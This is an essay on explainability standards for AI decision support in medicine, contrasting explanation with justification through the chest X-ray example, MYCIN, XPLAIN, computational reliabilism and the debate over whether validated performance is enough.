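# Explainability standards for AI systems and what explanations justify to users and experts

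## What explanation, justification and trust mean for AI systems

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives the outputs it gives. The field that studies it is called explainable AI (XAI). It has grown along with machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to make decisions, without anyone writing down the steps. A doctor or loan applicant who receives an output from such a program may reasonably want an explanation too.

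An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, or of how it behaves in general. A justification is a set of reasons to think that an output is correct, or that acting on it is right, whether or not those reasons helped produce it. Everyday English treats the two as the same. *Asking Why in AI*, an article that looks at machine learning from the perspective of older AI research, gives the common definition of an explanation as a reason or justification for an action or belief. This rarely does harm between people, but with a machine that has learned to read X-rays, someone may have an explanation and no justification, or the reverse.

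### A chest X-ray and four questions

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a program trained on many labelled X-rays classifies the patient's chest X-ray as showing pneumonia. The program is an opaque system, or black box, meaning that people cannot follow its steps from the pixels to the word "pneumonia". The clinician in charge may ask what drove this output, whether it is correct, whether clinicians can rely on the system in general, and whether treatment is the right decision for this patient.

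Suppose someone establishes that the output depended on a marker in the corner of the film showing that it came from a portable machine. Portable machines are used for patients too ill to walk to the radiology department, so the marker and pneumonia were correlated in the training images. The clinician now has a true and alarming account of the cause, but the patient may still have pneumonia. Or suppose the output depended on a white patch in the lower right lung, where a radiologist would look, but the patch is fluid from a failing heart. The output is then wrong even though it was based on a reasonable feature.

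The clinician can use a radiologist's reading, a blood test or a sputum culture to check whether the patient has pneumonia, but none of these shows what happened inside the program.

Evidence about the system in general comes from validation, which tests its accuracy and safety on cases like those it will be used on. Suppose that in validation the program flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and clears 90% of patients without it. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have pneumonia, it will flag 90 who have the disease and 90 who don't, so a flagged patient has only a 50% chance of having it. On a ward where half the patients have pneumonia, a flag from the same program is right 90% of the time. Clinicians can therefore use a reliability figure to judge a single output only if they also know something about the patients being assessed, such as how common pneumonia is among them.

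Evidence is enough to justify a belief, such as a diagnosis, but justifying an action, such as treatment, also requires an account of what is at stake and what the patient wants. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has pneumonia, *B* the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and *H* the harm of treating one who does not. Treating does more good than harm on average when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%. A clinician who thinks pneumonia is 50% likely should then treat, even though they could not claim to know that the patient has it. Conversely, treatment may be unjustified even when the diagnosis is certain, for example if the patient is dying of something else and has refused further treatment.

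### Reasons, opacity and trust

Philosophers of action make a related distinction between motivating reasons, which actually led an agent to a decision, and normative reasons, which count in favour of a decision whether or not they influenced the agent. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics because last week's patient died of a pneumonia that everybody missed, the memory of that death is the motivating reason. The present patient's fever and raised white-cell count are normative reasons for the same prescription, even if the doctor never looked at them. An explanation of the decision has to cite the memory, while a justification can leave it out. When people decide well, their motivating reasons are usually also normative ones, which is probably why the word "reason" is used for both. It is doubtful that a neural network has motivating reasons in any sense, so "cause" is a safer word for whatever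 drove its output.

An AI system can be opaque because of its size or because it is kept secret. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) note in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that the internal state of a learned function may consist of millions of interdependent values. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, list secrecy as a separate barrier, since an owner may keep even a simple algorithm as a trade secret. The opposite of an opaque system is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. One example is a severity score that gives a pneumonia patient one point each for confusion, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age over 65.

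For an opaque system, people have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the system itself produces after the output. For X-rays, this is often a heat map that colours the regions that most influenced the result. It is easy to confuse an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what produced the output, with its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person. A heat map centred on the white patch will look plausible to any radiologist, even if the program's output depended on the corner marker.

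Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. A clinician may trust a bad system or refuse to trust a good one. A clinician may also trust a good system for a poor reason, such as its polished interface, in which case the trust is correct only by luck. Trust is justified when it rests on evidence that the system is trustworthy, rather than on a feeling of confidence. These distinctions matter most in decision support, where a system advises and a person makes the final decision. Appropriate reliance then means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, while overreliance means following it even when it is wrong.

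### MYCIN's rules and what they left out

AI researchers encountered the difference between explanation and justification decades ago, in programs that were fully transparent. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and for bacteria in the blood. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from experts, each with a "certainty factor" for the strength of the conclusion. One rule was that if the organism is Gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that might establish it, and then to the facts those rules needed. It prompted the physician for some of those facts.

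Whenever MYCIN prompted for information, the physician could type WHY or HOW. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give a sample consultation in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, in which the program prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displays the current goal, which is to find the organism's category, and the rule being applied. It also lists what the program has already established, which is that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and "facultative", meaning that it can live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Typing WHY again displays the higher goal, showing that the category is used to determine the organism's identity. Typing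 HOW shows where a finding came from. For the finding that the organism is facultative, it returns the number of the rule that supplied it, and for the Gram stain it returns "You said so". MYCIN could give these answers because it kept a tree of its goals and recorded under each goal which rules it had tried and why any had failed.

These explanations are hard to fault for faithfulness, since MYCIN displayed the rules it had run. But Clancey found that they could do little for learners when he tried to teach medical students from the same rules through a tutoring program called GUIDON. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* examines a rule that forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight. The rule works, but it omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. A student who asks why can only get the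 rule back. Another rule links steroid treatment in a patient with bacterial meningitis to *E. coli* and two similar bacteria. MYCIN had no record that steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* identifies the same gap in a rule that pairs two antibiotics against the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. The rule does not mention that the drugs are paired because they reinforce each other.

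Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical rationale. The program tried rules in the order in which people had entered them, so it often considered one hypothesis before another only because of the rule numbers. Citing those numbers would explain the order faithfully but would not justify it. According to Clancey, MYCIN's certainty factors also generally combined the strength of the evidence for a disease with the importance of considering that disease when choosing a therapy. In terms of the X-ray case, a single number represented both the belief and the action, and a physician could not separate them.

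Clancey reports that physicians, too, very often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. It is also unclear where a justification should stop. Justifying the tetracycline rule leads through bone chemistry to the theory of chemical bonds, which is further than most people want to go. Clancey's answer is that an explanation satisfies when it connects to something the hearer already knows. This seems right about satisfaction, but it means that satisfaction depends partly on the hearer and is only limited evidence that the rule is sound.

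### XPLAIN and the missing knowledge

Swartout encountered the problem in another medical program, MIT's Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the toxic dose is not far above the useful one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud while Swartout answered. Swartout (1983) recounts in *XPLAIN* that some wanted to know how the program calculated a figure, and some did not understand what it was requesting. Others wanted a justification for temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout told them that the patient had surgery coming up, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

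The medical advisor discussed in Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* could translate its own code into English, but it could not give the medical reasons for what the code did. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, the translation states that, if the level is above 10, the program sets the "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and adds the condition to its list of reasons. Much of the output was bookkeeping of this sort. The translation does not mention that raised calcium makes the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. The editors who reprinted the paper still credit the advisor with an excellent level of performance. Swartout compares it to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers needed the medical reasoning to write the code, but they left it out of the program because the program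 could run without it.

XPLAIN was Swartout's remedy. It had a program write the advisor and keep a record of how it did so. This automatic programmer drew on two stores of knowledge:

- The domain model held facts about causes. Low potassium, high calcium and digitalis itself each increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, and this can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill.
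- The domain principles held general methods. One of them amounts to this: if some finding adds to a dangerous effect of a drug, check for the finding, and if the patient has it, give less of the drug.

To write the part that anticipates toxicity, the automatic programmer searched the model for every finding that fitted the principle. It found two, high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each. It broke goals into smaller goals in this way, from "Administer Digitalis" down to elementary operations such as addition, and stored the whole tree of goals.

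When XPLAIN's version of the advisor requested the potassium level, a physician who typed "why" got an answer from that tree. The answer was that the program was anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium increases automaticity, which may bring on fibrillation. Digitalis also increases automaticity, so the program lowered the dose when potassium was low. The answer for calcium, the next item, was shorter and referred to the analogy with potassium.

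In XPLAIN, explanation and justification coincide because the code was generated from a model of the medical domain. The justification is therefore only as good as that model. If someone had entered a false causal link, XPLAIN would have produced a dosing rule from it and justified that rule in the same way as a correct one. Swartout expected physicians to catch some of these failures by reading the justification, and in particular to notice when a program was operating outside its area of expertise. That is plausible for a physician who knows the pharmacology, but less so for one who consults the program because they don't.

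### Definitions for systems that learn

A system that learns from examples has no such tree, because its internal values do not come from a chain of medical reasoning. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, illustrates the problem with an imaginary dialogue. A program explains that it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle because the animal has eight legs. When asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "spider". The program can trace its answer back only to those labels, and not to underlying knowledge such as the physiology that XPLAIN used.

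Biran and McKeown (2017) argue in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* that explaining how a machine learning model reached a prediction does not justify the prediction to experts in medicine or finance who are not also experts in statistics, however openly the developers present the model. These users still need to be able to justify their trust in the prediction. With older rule-based programs, showing users how the program reached its conclusion was often enough, because they could follow the rules and judge for themselves.

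In a 2014 paper, which Mittelstadt and colleagues quote, the same two authors put the distinction as a pair of questions. An explanation answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and a justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" In a 2017 survey that Miller follows, Biran and Cotton instead define a justification as an account of why a decision is good, without necessarily aiming to describe the actual process of deciding. The two versions are not quite equivalent, because whether the patient has pneumonia (a correct prediction) is a different question from whether treating the patient is the right thing to do (a good decision). The threshold arithmetic above shows how much the answers can differ. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, define "algorithmic justifiability" as the ability of an algorithm to provide understanding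 of why its decision is correct, and hold that it serves people better than transparency does.

The related terms "interpretability" and "explainability" are less settled, so readers have to check how each source uses them. Miller adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats "explainability" as a synonym. The US standards institute NIST (2021) treats the two as distinct requirements, and ties interpretation to what an output means for the system's purpose and the user's goals.

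Miller argues more broadly that a list of causes is not yet an explanation in the ordinary sense. People ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, expect one or two causes picked out of many, and expect the answer to fit what they already know. For the X-ray, a clinician might ask "why pneumonia rather than heart failure?", and a heat map of the whole lung hardly addresses that question.

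Mittelstadt and colleagues agree, and they also criticise the tools. Most post-hoc methods fit a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one, often only for cases similar to the one being explained. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these simple models to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers within its range but fails outside it. An expert who knows the range can use such a model safely, but a lay person who thinks it describes how the whole system works will be misled. An accurate explanation of one output is not evidence that the system is trustworthy overall. The researchers do link explanation to justification, because people who explain themselves in conversation are usually also arguing for something. A useful explanation would let a patient or an applicant dispute the decision.

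### Persuading without informing

Builders of medical programs considered early on how explanations could persuade users. Wallis and Shortliffe list four functions of a good explanation, one of which is that it may persuade users that unexpected advice is appropriate. There is nothing wrong with that if the advice is sound, but the risk is that a false explanation can persuade them too. Clancey mentions that teachers long had medical students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that story, though it remains a good way to remember the rule.

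Miller warns that if an explanation is meant to generate trust, persuading the user that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation might be the better one to give. The explainer's goal would then differ from that of the listener, who wants to understand. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that somebody could exploit this difference by giving rational-seeming grounds for an unjustified decision so that nobody contests it. For instance, a lender might attribute a refusal to an applicant's postcode when the postcode is a proxy for race. Mueller and colleagues accept persuasion as a partial aim of explanation, but only if it results from users understanding how the system works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it.

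A justification can inform users. Biran and McKeown tested theirs on a program that predicted whether share prices would rise or fall over ten working days. The justifications combined statements about the evidence behind a prediction, including evidence that would normally be expected but was missing, with background sentences from Wikipedia about what each measure means. The background sentences played no part in the prediction, so they helped justify it without explaining it. Thirty-three people recruited online answered 1,948 questions about whether to buy. Their accuracy rose from 23.9% with the prediction alone to 32.2% when they also saw the text and a chart. Their agreement with the program fell from 85.2% to 81.3%, so the justifications did not simply make people follow it more. The result deserves only modest weight, because even 32.2% is well below the accuracy expected from tossing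 a coin.

An explanation is informative, rather than merely persuasive, if its chance of appearing depends on whether the system is right. Suppose an X-ray program attaches the same fluent, accurate paragraph on how pneumonia looks on a film to every report of pneumonia. By Bayes' rule, reading the paragraph should multiply the clinician's odds that the patient has pneumonia by the probability that the paragraph appears when the report is right, divided by the probability that it appears when the report is wrong. Both probabilities are 1, so a clinician who was at even odds before reading the paragraph should still be at even odds afterward, even if it makes them feel more confident.

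## The view that tested performance is enough

If an explanation would look the same whether or not the system was right, a clinician might as well ignore it and look at the system's record. This is roughly what Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the Validation View. On this view, once an opaque system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices, a clinician may use its output in making decisions without an explanation of the individual output. People who hold the view can still value explanations, for example as a tool for developers, but they deny that explanations are what makes it reasonable to rely on a system, and they think requiring them can harm patients.

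### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Pharmacologists still disagree about how paracetamol relieves pain, though they understand much better how an overdose damages the liver. Doctors recommend it because trials and decades of use have shown that it works and at what dose it becomes dangerous.

The philosopher Alex John London built an influential argument on cases like this in 2019. His own examples, quoted in Buijsman's *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023), are aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it remains uncertain why it works. They can rarely calculate from theory whether a treatment will work, as a structural engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand, so they have to rely on evidence that it worked in other patients.

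Plausible medical theories have also done harm, and it took trials to show that they were wrong. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue would leave less cancer to return. Trials eventually showed that women who had smaller operations lived just as long. Researchers also expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, people who took them got lung cancer more often than those who took a placebo.

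London concludes that accuracy should come before rationales, because demanding explanations may lower performance and delay systems that would help patients (summarised by Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026, in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*). Suppose a screening programme covers 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have cancer. An opaque system that detects 95% of cancers finds 950, and an interpretable model that detects 90% finds 900. If both raise the same number of false alarms, a health service that picks the interpretable model misses fifty more cancers, and it needs to be able to say how interpretability benefited those fifty people.

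This argument depends on opaque models being more accurate than interpretable ones. Mattioli and Pelillo point to recent work in which interpretable or causal models performed as well as the best opaque ones. In such cases, the argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque system.

Buijsman objects to the comparison with drugs. A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works can still say why they prescribed it, such as that it helped similar patients in trials. An AI system that offers a diagnosis is doing part of the doctor's job, so its output is more like the doctor's decision than like the drug. London's defenders could reply that a doctor who follows a validated program has the same kind of reason, namely that the program has been right in trials. That seems correct, but it only explains why the doctor consulted the program, not why the program's output for this patient was pneumonia.

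### Computational reliabilism

London's argument is specific to medicine and other fields where causal knowledge is limited. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, to explain more generally why a good record justifies belief. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can describe that process. For example, someone who reads the time from a good watch is justified in believing it is ten o'clock even if they don't know how a watch works.

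Durán and Jongsma call their version computational reliabilism, which Durán first developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. Stated formally, the theory is that a system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy if the system is reliable than if an unreliable process produced its earlier good results by luck. In Durán and Jongsma's example, an opaque program calculates chemotherapy doses, and medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because a reliable program produced it.

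The formal statement is modest, since it separates skill from luck without setting any level of reliability. Most of the content lies in the four "reliability indicators" that tell people whether a system is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification compares a program's solutions with known solutions, and validation compares its outputs with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
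- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations of the methods that the developers used.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of the specialists who build, evaluate and approve the system.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) add that their list of indicators is open and unranked, and that trust comes in degrees depending on which indicators a system satisfies. They would accept estimates of a system's uncertainty as a further indicator. They are less clear about transparency. Their theory is meant to work without it, yet at one point they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque system is reliable.

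They also argue against relying on transparency alone. Suppose a second program, P, draws heat maps to show how the diagnostic program, A, reaches its outputs. A clinician reading a heat map needs a reason to think P depicts A correctly. If that reason is supposed to come from making P transparent, the clinician needs a third program to explain P, and so on.

Buijsman replies that the regress need not start. Many explanation tools are simple enough to understand, so their output just has to be faithful to A, and people can sometimes check that directly. For instance, a counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed A's output, and anyone with access to A can test the explanation by making that change. Buijsman seems right about the regress, but the reply partly supports the reliabilists, because the clinician ends up trusting the explanation tool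 based on a test.

### Why test accuracy is not the whole of reliability

Durán's later work tries to show that computational reliabilism involves more than a good test score. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) groups the indicators under three headings. Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates and data handling. Scientific practice concerns whether the system's categories and assumptions fit what specialists already know. Social scrutiny is the debate, testing and replication through which a research community accepts or rejects the results.

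Durán's main example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network had an AUC of 0.954. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, though Durán treats the score as an accuracy of about 95%. Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve, which they took as evidence that the original score did not come from memorising the training photographs.

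Durán holds that this network's classification of a person as a criminal does not justify anyone in believing that the person is one. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any research on crime. Developers can also produce high accuracy by choosing the data and adjusting the settings.

The contrasting case is BenevolentAI. In 2020, this system used a large graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, particularly in patients with poor immunity. The team behind the result largely accepted the concern, and later laboratory tests supported the drug. Durán counts this debate as part of what justified the result.

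Most people will agree with Durán about the face classifier, but a reliabilist's reason for agreeing is less clear. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If the network really were right about 95% of new faces, it would meet that definition, and the demand that it also fit with criminology would need some other basis. A better reading is that fit with existing knowledge is evidence of whether a test score will hold on other data. Durán does doubt that the network would do as well on larger and more diverse data. This reading supports Durán's verdict and keeps the theory about reliability. Durán admits that the theory doesn't fully explain how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict, so a hospital that adopted it would have a list of things to check but no rule for combining the results.

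Computational reliabilism is also narrower than the Validation View in one respect. Durán and Jongsma think a reliable system justifies physicians in believing its output, but not yet in acting on it. Suppose a system correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can trust the system and claim to be putting safety first. In the commentary *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action, and still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

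### Krishnan's three problems

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan asked what people want explanations for, and whether they could get it another way. According to Pedeferri (2021), Krishnan regards interpretability in *Against Interpretability* as a poorly defined means to other ends, and recommends focusing on those ends. Buijsman lists three of these ends, which Krishnan treats as problems that opacity might cause.

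The problem of justification is that people may have no good reason to believe an output they cannot understand. Krishnan answers with reliabilism, a respectable account of justified belief that does not require understanding. Krishnan adds that describing what happened inside a neural network often would not justify its output anyway. It would be like asking someone why they gave an answer and being told which of their neurons fired.

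An opaque system may discriminate against some groups without anyone noticing. To detect this, Krishnan recommends examining the outcomes and the training data. If a program misses twice as many cancers in women as in men, comparing error rates will reveal it without anyone having to follow the calculation. Buijsman mostly agrees, but notes that such measures may not catch every case in practice and that explanations might help find the rest.

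The problem of reconciliation arises when a clinician has to combine the system's output with other evidence. Krishnan proposes finding out which features the system responds to. Agreement between the system and the clinician is strong evidence if they rely on different features, but if they rely on the same ones, it mainly confirms that the clinician is handling the information sensibly.

How much an X-ray program's flag adds to a radiologist's depends on whether the two make the same errors. Suppose each flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who do not, and a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone reads the X-ray. One flag raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the two make their errors independently, a second flag raises the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If they are responding to the same white patch and always err together, the second flag leaves the probability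 at 90%.

The same arithmetic shows a limit of this reply, which looks like the weakest of Krishnan's three. If the program flags the patient and an equally accurate, independent radiologist does not, the two findings cancel and the clinician is back at even odds. Buijsman points out that people who disagree in this way ask each other for reasons, because they want to know who has handled the evidence better. Neither a list of features nor two identical accuracy figures would settle that.

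### The medical case against post-hoc explanations

Medical and legal researchers reached similar conclusions in 2021 by examining the available explanations. Holm quotes an article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who call for "thorough and rigorous validation" across as many populations as possible. They want evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately.

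Part of the case for this view concerns what Holm calls the interpretability gap. A heat map shows where the important parts of an image are, but not what made them important. If the map highlights the lower right lung, a radiologist will probably assume that the program responded to what a radiologist would look for there, but it may have responded to something else in the same place. Holm suggests adding text that names the relevant features, which would narrow the gap if the text were accurate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's related worry that people regard explainable AI as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

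Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a fuller case in *Science* in July 2021. They criticize the usual kind of post-hoc explanation, in which a simpler model approximates an opaque one, but they don't generally object to interpretable models. The approximation cannot be perfect, or the opaque model would be unnecessary. They therefore think these explanations give users only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works.

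They also raise practical objections. Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and a doctor who saw this would reasonably doubt the system. An investigator who relies on an approximate explanation after a mistake may look for the cause in the wrong place. Users may also build their own story around an explanation and become overconfident. And if regulators approve only systems that a simple model can imitate well, they may rule out the most accurate ones in areas such as image recognition and genetics.

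Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a system performs when its intended users operate it, and to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They compare medical AI to prescription drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it and that other experts scrutinise it, so they defer to experts they have reason to trust. Babic and colleagues would also let users vary the inputs and watch how the output changes.

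Anyone who defends an opaque system by comparing it to a drug such as paracetamol should be able to cite trials of the system, a high standard that most systems had not met. Babic and colleagues themselves note that most AI-based devices had by then reached the US market by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, usually without any clinical trial.

They also make an exception for systems that predict kidney damage in order to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. Here they favour an interpretable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because people who compete for a scarce resource have a claim to know the rules in advance. So even they accept that validation is not always enough.

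### A system that is right for 950 patients in 1,000

Suppose a hospital validates an X-ray program on 1,000 patients, and the program is right for 950 of them, or 95%. Fifty of the patients were too ill to leave the ward, so staff scanned them on a portable machine. The program was right for 30 of these 50 patients (60%) and for 920 of the other 950 (about 97%). A clinician now has the program's output for a new patient who was scanned on the portable machine. What does the 95% figure justify?

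If the clinician knows the portable results, the answer is very little. The relevant figure is 60%, and even that is uncertain, because with only 50 patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. If the clinician doesn't know that the machine matters, 95% confidence is reasonable given what they know, but far too high for this patient.

A clinician who suspects that the machine matters, but has no separate figure for it, cannot tell from the average how reliable the program is for portable patients, who include the sickest. The program made 50 errors and there were 50 portable patients, so it could have been wrong about all of them or none of them. In general, if a fraction *e* of all outputs are wrong and a subgroup makes up a fraction *s* of the patients, up to *e*/*s* of the outputs for that subgroup may be wrong. With a 5% error rate overall, a subgroup of 200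 patients in 1,000 could have an error rate of up to 25%, and a subgroup of 50 or fewer could have one of up to 100%.

Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem for reliabilism. Any output can be described as the result of many processes, such as this program reading X-rays, or this program reading portable X-rays at night. Each process may have a different success rate, and a reliabilist has to say which rate counts.

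The natural reply is to use the narrowest group for which there is good evidence, test systems by subgroup, and keep monitoring them in use. Durán already accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgement. The reply works well for the portable machine, because once the hospital has the 60% figure, it can tell clinicians to disregard the program for those patients.

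It works only because someone thought to separate the results by machine. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 possible subgroups, more than the number of patients in the validation study. Monitoring overall accuracy would not help either, because the 95% figure already includes the errors on portable X-rays and would stay steady as long as the mix of patients did. Buijsman expects Krishnan to suggest outlier detection software, which can flag cases unlike the training data. As Buijsman says, this software cannot distinguish the unusual cases the system handles well from those it gets badly wrong. It may also not flag portable X-rays if the training data contained many of them.

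If a heat map kept highlighting the marker in the corner of portable films, a developer might think to split the results by machine. Babic and colleagues allow for this use, accepting that approximate explanations may help researchers generate hypotheses to test. The heat map would show the developer where to look, but the evidence that the program fails on portable films would still come from the test.

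The philosopher Florian Boge and the bioinformatician Axel Mosig go further. In Mattioli and Pelillo's summary, they hold that explanations in medical AI should meet scientific standards, meaning they should be testable and tied to causal hypotheses. For example, a developer can test the hypothesis that a program relies on the corner marker by covering the marker and running the program again. Such testing answers part of the complaint about ersatz understanding, because a hypothesis that survives it is more than a plausible story. But it does not show that a clinician needs the explanation once someone has fixed the fault.

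According to Mattioli and Pelillo, Christian Herzog objects to London's view on the grounds that accuracy alone cannot ground trust, which also needs justification, transparency and accountability from the people and institutions that use the technology. Herzog also worries that clinicians will stop checking a system that is usually right. A clinician who has seen the program succeed for months has little reason to be on guard when one of the portable patients arrives. Better validation answers only part of the objection, because it can reveal a subgroup on which the program does poorly but does not settle who is accountable for errors that nobody tested for.

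### Whether human experts meet the standard

Defenders of tested performance also argue that human reasoning is opaque, yet hospitals rely on it every day. Nobody can trace the brain activity that leads a radiologist from an X-ray to a diagnosis of pneumonia. If patients accept that, defenders see no reason for them to expect more of a machine.

Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, trace this double-standard argument to London. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues also developed it in 2019, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Durán and Jongsma cite them as rejecting the assumptions that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. Zerilli and colleagues still think that AI decisions should be explained, but in the everyday way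 that people explain decisions to each other, by citing reasons and leaving out the internal workings behind them.

Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead offer causes that seem plausible.

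In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this another way, by showing people pairs of photographs of faces and asking them to choose the more attractive one. Sometimes the researchers used a conjuring trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Most people did not notice, and many explained the choice they had not made, sometimes citing details that only the rejected face had.

Some later work suggests that people know their own reasons better than these experiments imply. In 2013, Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment with an interviewer who first helped some participants describe their choice carefully, and these participants noticed the switch 80% of the time. Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that the stocking result is weaker evidence than it appears. Shoppers probably compared the pairs in order and judged each against the last. If so, position was not the immediate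 cause of their choice, and they were not wrong to deny that it was. Choosing between near-identical stockings is also very different from making a diagnosis, where training gives people definite things to look for. The evidence supports the claim that people can sincerely give a false account of their reasons, but it does not show that they usually do so at work.

An inaccurate account of how someone reached a judgment can still give others something to check. A radiologist may be mistaken about what first caught their eye but point to a white patch that is really there, and a colleague can look at it and disagree.

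In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard by describing two kinds of situation in which people should demand more transparency from an algorithm than from a human. There are also practical reasons for the double standard. Colleagues know from experience what kinds of mistake a tired radiologist makes, whereas a program may fail in ways that no person would. A fault in a program also recurs in every hospital that uses it.

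Uwe Peters gave a different reply in 2022. People often try to live up to the reasons they give for a decision. A doctor who tells a colleague that they prescribe antibiotics only when the white-cell count is high will feel some pressure to check the count next time. Giving the reason can therefore make the doctor's later conduct more predictable, even if the reason didn't accurately describe what the doctor had done before. A heat map doesn't constrain what the program does next in this way. This seems to be the best of the replies, because it accepts the psychological evidence and still finds a difference. It applies less well to a one-off decision, because the doctor has no later occasion to live up to the reason.

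Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, does not conclude that AI must be fully transparent. Peters describes a neuroradiologist who supports a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease in three ways. She highlights the protein plaques in a region of the brain, notes that she trained on thousands of patients' scans, and adds that her previous classifications were highly accurate. An AI system could offer a rough equivalent of each. Her training and record are the sort of evidence a reliabilist would ask for, while only the plaques concern this particular patient.

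### How opinion divides

To find out how common these positions are, Freyer and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed work published in English between 2016 and 2024. Of the 1,662 documents they found, 44 took an explicit position on whether AI decision support in healthcare must be explainable. Twenty-seven of these argued against a general requirement and 17 argued for one.

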